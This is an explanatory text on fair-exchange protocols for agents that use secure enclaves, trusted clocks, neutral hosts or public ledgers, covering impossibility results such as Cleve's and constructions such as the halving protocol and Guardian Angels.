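A protocol is *fair* if either both parties get their result or neither does. A protocol that never gives anyone a result is therefore fair, so *Fair Exchange with Guardian Angels* (Avoine and Vaudenay, 2003) adds two requirements. The exchange must succeed when both sides behave honestly, and an honest party must always be able to reach a point, in finite time, where it can safely stop. The second requirement is *timeliness*, which in practice means that an honest party finishes within a known time, with a result or an abort. Agents also want *liveness*, meaning that the computation eventually completes when both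 of them want it to. Fairness and timeliness don't guarantee liveness, because a machine that crashes halfway through every deal can still be fair and timely.

### When one enclave serves both sides

A shared enclave solves the problem if a neutral host delivers everything. In the single-server protocol, an agent who quits before sending its "ok" stops the deal but learns nothing. An agent who quits afterwards can't stop the other from learning the price, because the host delivers each copy separately. If the seller's connection fails before her copy arrives, she can collect it when she reconnects.

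The program also needs a rule for when an agent never sends its "ok", such as aborting after an hour. The host can supply the time. A host that lies about the time can abort the deal early or keep the agents waiting, but it could do both anyway by switching the machine off.

#### A host that takes sides

A host that favours the buyer can deliver the buyer's copy and withhold the seller's. The obvious fixes can still leave one agent without a readable copy. If the program releases the buyer's copy only after the seller signs a receipt for hers, the host must deliver hers first, but she can then read the price and refuse to sign. The program could instead have both agents sign for locked copies and then release the key that opens them, but the host could then deliver the key only to the buyer.

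A penalty can make this unprofitable. The host pays a deposit into a blockchain contract and loses it unless it publishes both encrypted results by a deadline. In the sale, knowing the seller's limit is worth up to 20 to the buyer, so a deposit of more than 20 should be enough. But Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, object that penalties work only if the parties can estimate how much a cheat would gain. Someone may value exclusive knowledge of a result very highly, and sometimes nobody can estimate its value.

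#### A host that crashes

If the machine stops before it has computed the price, neither agent has learned anything, and they can start again elsewhere. A crash between the two deliveries is worse because only one agent gets the price, even though nobody cheated. The host can prevent this by storing both encrypted copies on a second server before it sends either.

A crash can also destroy property. If the enclave generated the only key to the buyer's money and never saved it, the money is lost with the enclave's memory. The agents can avoid this with a refund rule, such as a contract that returns the money on Friday unless the enclave has signed a payment by then. But a dishonest host could exploit the rule by releasing the goods to the buyer on Thursday and holding back the payment order until his refund arrives. If one ledger records both the money and the goods, a single transaction that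 moves both prevents this.

A backup host makes a run more likely to finish, but it needs both strategies too, which puts each secret on two machines. It must also take over only when the first machine has stopped. If the first machine is only slow, the backup produces a second run, which may give a different price and reveals more about the strategies. Two machines can't prevent this on their own, because a crashed machine and a cut cable both result in no response. With three machines, any two that can reach each other can declare that the third has failed, and a machine that can reach neither of the others must not release anything.

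### Two owners without a clock

When each side has its own enclave, the two owners have to carry the messages between the enclaves. Richard Cleve proved in the 1980s that two parties cannot, in general, compute a result together fairly. Pass and colleagues point out that his proof still applies when both parties have secure processors without trusted clocks.

Cleve's example was a coin toss. Suppose the buyer wants heads and sees the result first. If it is tails, he disconnects, and the seller has to toss her own coin. That coin comes up heads half the time, so she ends up with heads 75% of the time instead of 50%.

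The midpoint rule has the same problem. Suppose the seller randomly submits 60 or 61 and the buyer randomly submits 100 or 101. The price is then 80, 80.5 or 81, and it ends in .5 exactly half the time. A fair way to compute the price would therefore also be a fair way to toss a coin, which Cleve ruled out.

Some functions are exceptions to the rule. *Complete fairness in secure two-party computation* gives fair protocols for a class of functions that includes AND, OR and the Millionaires' Problem, provided the range of possible inputs isn't too large. A sale at a fixed price of 80 is an AND, since it goes ahead only if both the seller and the buyer say yes. Two agents could therefore settle it fairly on ordinary computers, without an enclave or neutral party.

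### Halving the release time

A trusted clock is a time source inside the enclave that the host cannot speed up, slow down or reset. In Theorem 5, Pass and colleagues prove that two parties whose processors both have trusted clocks can compute any function with a limited form of fairness. If a cheating party learns the result by round r, the honest party learns it by round 2r.

1. Each agent gives its number to its own enclave. The enclaves swap the numbers over an encrypted channel, and each computes the price.
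2. Neither enclave reveals the price yet. Each sets a release time in the distant future, say 2⁴⁰ milliseconds from the start, which is about 35 years.
3. The enclaves take turns sending each other encrypted acknowledgements. Whenever an enclave receives one, it halves its own release time.
4. After 40 halvings, the release time is down to one millisecond, and both owners can read the price.

The buyer can block the acknowledgements his enclave sends, but he can't forge the seller's. His enclave can therefore be at most one halving ahead of hers. The table shows how long each side waits if he accepts her latest acknowledgement and then blocks his own.

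| Halvings on the buyer's side when he quits | Buyer waits | Seller waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 days | 25 days |
| 20 | 17 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 30 | 1 second | 2 seconds |

If he quits before the first acknowledgement, both sides face the full 35 years.

The idea comes from older protocols in which two parties reveal their secrets bit by bit. If one quits, the other computes the missing bits by trial and error. According to Avoine and Vaudenay, this is fair only if both have about the same computing power. With clocks, extra computing power gives neither party an advantage, and Pass and colleagues note in their slides that nobody wastes any computation.

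#### Choosing when to quit

The cheating party still decides how long the gap will be, and Choudhuri and colleagues object that it can stretch the gap to minutes or hours. *Hidden ∆-fairness* (Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters when there is a deadline. Two traders compare their secret forecasts and agree to act only if the forecasts match. If the market closes in half an hour, one of them can quit after 20 halvings, read the result after 17 minutes and trade alone. The other trader doesn't get the result until five minutes after the market has closed.

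Bayreuther and colleagues have the enclaves randomly choose the starting delay and how quickly it shrinks, and keep both secret. A hidden coin toss also decides which enclave is ahead. A cheating party no longer knows which message to block, and half the time it gets the result no earlier than the honest party. On their test server, an enclave took 0.3 milliseconds to process each acknowledgement, so most of the running time is network delay.

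Hiding the delays makes it harder to time an exit well, but it can also make a lucky exit more damaging. In the paper's example, the delays shrink by a factor of four each round, and a cheat who wins the hidden toss waits one round while the honest party waits 16. Under the original protocol, the honest party would have waited at most twice as long as the cheat.

### When one party owns the only machine

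If the buyer has an enclave with a trusted clock and the seller has only an ordinary computer, the two cannot compute some functions fairly, even with the trusted third party that repaired the single-server protocol (Theorem 6).

The proof considers two parties who want to swap signatures on a contract. Suppose a fair protocol exists, and its last message goes from the buyer to the seller. The buyer could quit just before sending it. If he can already produce the seller's signature, fairness requires that the seller can produce his, so the last message was unnecessary. Deleting it gives a shorter fair protocol, whose last message is unnecessary for the same reason. Repeating this step eventually removes every message, so the parties would have to swap signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

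If both sides have clocks, the argument fails because every deletion lengthens how long the honest party may have to wait. After enough deletions, the wait is too long for the argument to prove anything. But a seller without an enclave can't be made to wait, because she can run her half of the protocol on her own computer with the clock set forward and get the result at once. This resets the waiting time at every second deletion, so the argument works.

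Theorem 6 is about a machine that one of the two parties owns. It doesn't apply to a neutral third-party host, who can deliver both copies. But if the host secretly works for the buyer, the two count as one party and the theorem applies. It also applies if the seller agrees to use a shared enclave on the buyer's own server.

#### A fair coin from one machine

One enclave with a clock is still enough for a fair coin toss, as Theorem 7 shows. Suppose again that the buyer owns it.

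1. In rounds 1 and 2, the buyer's enclave and the seller set up an encrypted channel.
2. In round 3, the enclave tosses a coin and sends the result to the seller over that channel. The buyer carries the message but can't read it.
3. If nothing arrives by the end of round 3, the seller tosses a coin of her own and uses that.
4. In round 4, the enclave shows the result to the buyer.

The buyer can still block the message in round 3, but he has to decide before he knows whether he likes the result. Blocking it replaces one fair coin with another, so he gains nothing. The full security proof again needs the third party with a master key.

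Two agents need only such a coin to take turns between A and B in the earlier example, but in the market-entry game they also need a commitment to obey it.

### Trusted clocks in current hardware

Agents can't rely on SGX for a trusted clock today, although Pass and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it offers one. Intel provided the clock through the same supporting service as SGX's monotonic counters, and cloud servers have neither. Even where the clock exists, it gives only the "no-earlier-than" reading described at the start, because the host can delay the message that carries the reading.

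Such a reading is probably enough for the halving protocol. Each owner hosts its own enclave and would like it to release the price early, but delaying the clock's messages makes the enclave measure less time than has passed, so the owner would only wait longer. The same applies to the coin toss, where the buyer would gain only if round 4 came earlier. A delayed clock is dangerous when a program must reject something that comes too late. If the buyer's enclave may accept an offer only until noon, the buyer can hold back the clock's messages and accept at one o'clock.

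Newer platforms protect time measurement somewhat better. AMD's SEV-SNP has an optional feature, Secure TSC, designed to stop the host from altering the processor time counter that a protected virtual machine reads. Intel's TDX is designed to protect the same counter. The counter measures elapsed time, not the date, and protecting it doesn't stop the host from pausing the virtual machine.

An outside server can replace the clock by signing the current time on request, as Bayreuther and colleagues suggest. The host can delay these signatures too, but it can't get a signature for a future time unless the server issues one early. The server receives no information about the deal, so the parties don't have to trust it as much as a host that holds both strategies.

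### Hiding the last message

The Guardian Angels protocol by Avoine and Vaudenay needs no trusted clock. The "angels" are tamper-proof devices such as smart cards, one for each party, and they can communicate only through their owners. In the sale, enclaves would serve as the angels.

1. The enclaves swap the numbers and compute the price. Each gives its owner an encrypted copy and keeps the key.
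2. The seller's enclave secretly draws a random number C and sends it to the buyer's enclave, encrypted. This counts as the first message.
3. The enclaves take turns sending each other encrypted messages with nothing in them, until they have exchanged C messages in total. If an expected message doesn't arrive, the waiting enclave gives up and never releases its key.
4. Otherwise, each enclave gives its owner the key.

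The owners don't know C and every message looks the same, so neither can tell which message is the last. If the buyer blocks an earlier message, both enclaves abort and nobody gets the price. He gets the price and the seller doesn't only if he blocks the last message, because his enclave has finished while hers is still waiting. The enclaves have no clocks, so each owner tells its enclave when to stop waiting. An enclave that has finished also produces no output until its owner reports a time-out, because otherwise its behaviour would reveal which message was the last.

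The protection depends on how the enclave draws C. Suppose that after each message, the enclave decides with 1% probability that it was the last. The exchange takes 100 messages on average, and a cut at any point has a 1% chance of succeeding. A uniform draw between 1 and 100 needs only 50.5 messages on average.

| How the enclave draws C | Average messages | Chance of an unfair ending | Chance of success at the best moment to cut |
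|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with a chance of 1% each time | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Any number from 1 to 100, equally likely | 50.5 | 1% | 100% |

The uniform draw lets a buyer try to cheat without risk. He behaves honestly through the first 99 messages, and usually the exchange finishes by then and he gets an ordinary deal. If it reaches the hundredth message, which his own enclave sends, he knows it is the last one and blocks it. Under the 1% rule, blocking any message is a risk. Avoine and Vaudenay prove that no other way of drawing C does better, and that the enclaves need at least 100 messages on average to hold every cut to a 1% chance.

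In the sale, an honest buyer gains 20. If he blocks a message under the 1% rule, he has a 1% chance of learning the seller's limit and buying at 60, for a gain of 40, and a 99% chance of getting nothing, so his average gain is 0.4. This holds only if a failed exchange ends the deal. If the seller blames the network and starts again, he can keep trying, with a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Her program therefore has to limit his attempts, which requires attestations that identify his machine.

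With a delay of 10 milliseconds per message, 100 messages take about a second, and getting the risk down to 0.1% would take ten seconds. For tiny payments, Avoine and Vaudenay suggest stopping with a probability of one half after each message. This takes two messages on average and halves the risk for whoever would otherwise have to pay first.

### Two hosts or three

Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues (2005), in *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules*, study when hosts can exchange items with no risk of unfairness if every host has a tamper-proof module but dishonest hosts can drop messages. A fair and timely exchange is always possible if a majority of the hosts are honest. If half may be dishonest, no deterministic protocol can guarantee one. This limit applies to a pair of enclaves, because one dishonest host is half of the two.

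#### Why the halving protocol is not a counterexample

The halving protocol seems to contradict this, since it has two hosts, tolerates one cheat and does not rely on chance. The two results differ in how they treat a very early exit. Suppose the buyer receives the seller's number and quits before sending his own. His enclave can compute the price and start its countdown, but the seller's enclave has nothing to release. He would learn the price after 35 years, and she would never learn it. Bayreuther and colleagues note that the original proof can ignore this case because the starting delay is longer than any attacker could wait. The theorem by Avoine and colleagues does not exclude it.

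Shortening the delay removes the protection. If the countdown started at 17 minutes, the buyer could withhold his number, wait 17 minutes and read the price alone.

Adding a deadline doesn't work either. Suppose each enclave erases the price if an hour passes without a new acknowledgement. The buyer can quit when his release time is 35 minutes and the seller's is 70. His enclave then shows him the price, but hers erases it ten minutes before it would have shown it to her. Two owners must therefore accept either a possible wait of many years or a small chance of unfairness, unless they bring in another machine.

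#### Adding a neutral enclave

If the agents add a neutral enclave to their two, there are three hosts, and any one of them may cheat. The method of Avoine and colleagues, reduced to three enclaves, works roughly as follows.

1. The agents' enclaves swap the numbers, and each computes the price without revealing it. The neutral enclave receives neither number.
2. Each agent's enclave sends "ready" to the other two once it has the price. The neutral enclave also sends "ready" to both.
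3. If an enclave's "ready" fails to arrive in time, the enclave that missed it writes the sender off, tells it so and ignores whatever else it sends. Each enclave also passes on every "ready" that it did receive.
4. An agent's enclave releases the price if it has a "ready" from all three, directly or passed on, and at least one of the other two confirms that it hasn't written this enclave off. Otherwise it erases the price.

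If the buyer blocks his "ready" message to the seller but lets it reach the neutral enclave, the neutral enclave passes it on and the seller gets the price. If he blocks it from reaching either one, the other two enclaves treat his as failed, and the seller's enclave erases the price. His own enclave erases it too, because it gets no confirmation from either of them. The neutral enclave's host can stop the deal by blocking that enclave's messages, but it can't give the price to only one side.

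The enclaves don't need trusted clocks here, because an honest host reports time-outs correctly and a dishonest one can only make its own enclave stop waiting too early or accept old messages. Neither produces a confirmation that the others didn't send.

A neutral machine in this role also needs less trust than one that hosts a shared enclave. It never holds a strategy or a price, so a hardware leak would expose neither. But the agents' own machines still hold both prices, as in any same-program pair, so adding the neutral machine improves fairness but not secrecy.

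The guarantee also assumes that honest hosts can reach each other in time, because an attacker who cuts off an honest host has in effect made it a second faulty one. For example, the buyer could send his "ready" only to the neutral enclave and then flood the seller's connection so that she never receives the copy. Only he would then get the price.

If the neutral host sides with the buyer, two of the three hosts are dishonest, and certainty is no longer possible. Avoine and colleagues therefore add a random number of fake rounds before the real vote, so that a cheating majority has to guess when the vote begins. An average of 99 fake rounds keeps the risk at 1%. However, the schedule that needs the fewest rounds has a maximum number of them, so cheats who wait for the last possible round again take no risk.

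*On solving fair exchange and related distributed problems in Byzantine environments* (2007), a doctoral thesis, proves that parties that may misbehave in any way can't exchange items fairly unless there is some identified process that all of them trust from the start.

### Delivery through a public ledger

A public ledger can replace the neutral enclave. The design by Choudhuri and colleagues requires a ledger where anyone can post, nobody can erase a post, and every post comes with an unforgeable proof of publication. Each agent has its own enclave, and the enclaves share a secret key.

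1. The agents run an ordinary joint computation, which may be unfair. It outputs the price encrypted under the enclaves' key. Each agent also puts in a random token, and the output includes a scrambled version of each token, so that the agents can later recognise the real ones.
2. If both agents have the encrypted price, they send each other their tokens.
3. To read the price, an agent posts both tokens on the ledger during an agreed period and shows the proof to its own enclave, which then decrypts.

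If the buyer quits after the first step, he has the encrypted price but not the seller's token, so neither of them can read it. If he quits after taking her token, he can learn the price only by posting both tokens to the ledger, where she can copy them and the proof to show to her own enclave. If the period ends without a valid post, she knows that neither will ever read the price. This gives the agents fairness and timeliness, with the ledger's numbering of posts replacing a clock.

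The agents can also avoid the ledger when nobody cheats. Once each holds both tokens, they swap the two halves of a second key, which opens another encrypted copy of the price. An agent who doesn't receive the other half uses the ledger instead.

Both sides have to trust the ledger, but only for fairness. If it fails, the numbers stay secret and the price stays correct. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest using the public logs of website certificates that Google and others already run, or a blockchain on which a group of users signs each block. Bitcoin's original design offers weaker protection, because its proof of publication is a set of solved computing puzzles. A buyer with enough time could solve them in private and show his enclave a post that the seller never sees. A trusted clock makes this harder, because he must present the proof within a short period.

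The method suits a pair of enclaves better than a shared one, because each agent needs its own enclave to open the price once the proof is public. Choudhuri and colleagues also describe a version without enclaves. It uses witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with a certain proof can open it, but the known ways of building witness encryption are very inefficient.

### Strategies that never halt

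A party can also stall a deal without touching the network, by submitting a strategy that runs forever. No general test can tell in advance whether a program will stop. The strategy might also stall only in some cases. For example, the buyer's program could negotiate normally but loop forever if the seller's offers suggest a limit above 55.

In a shared enclave, the supervisor program stops any strategy that exceeds the step limit. It can identify which strategy that was, so it can report the party responsible or keep a deposit. A missing network message doesn't show who was at fault.

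When a same-program pair runs both strategies on both machines, the limit must count steps, not seconds. Otherwise, the faster machine might finish in time and report a deal at 80 while the slower one reports no deal. With a limit on steps, both machines stop at the same point, provided they make the same random choices.

The seller's enclave in an own-program pair can't count the steps of the buyer's program, which runs on another machine. It can detect only that no reply has arrived, so it needs a time-out. The buyer can then think for longer than his program supposedly needs, or pretend that it is still running while he looks for a better offer. A short time-out limits this but also ends some honest negotiations, particularly when a large language model is slow to answer.

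Two honest strategies that run each other can also exceed the limit. If each program cooperates outright with a probability of 5%, as in Cooper and colleagues' method, the chain of simulations has 20 links on average. A supervisor that allowed 100 links would interrupt about one chain in 170, so the agents need to agree beforehand on how to treat an interruption. If an interrupted program counts as a defector, two agents that meant to cooperate will occasionally punish each other for running out of steps.
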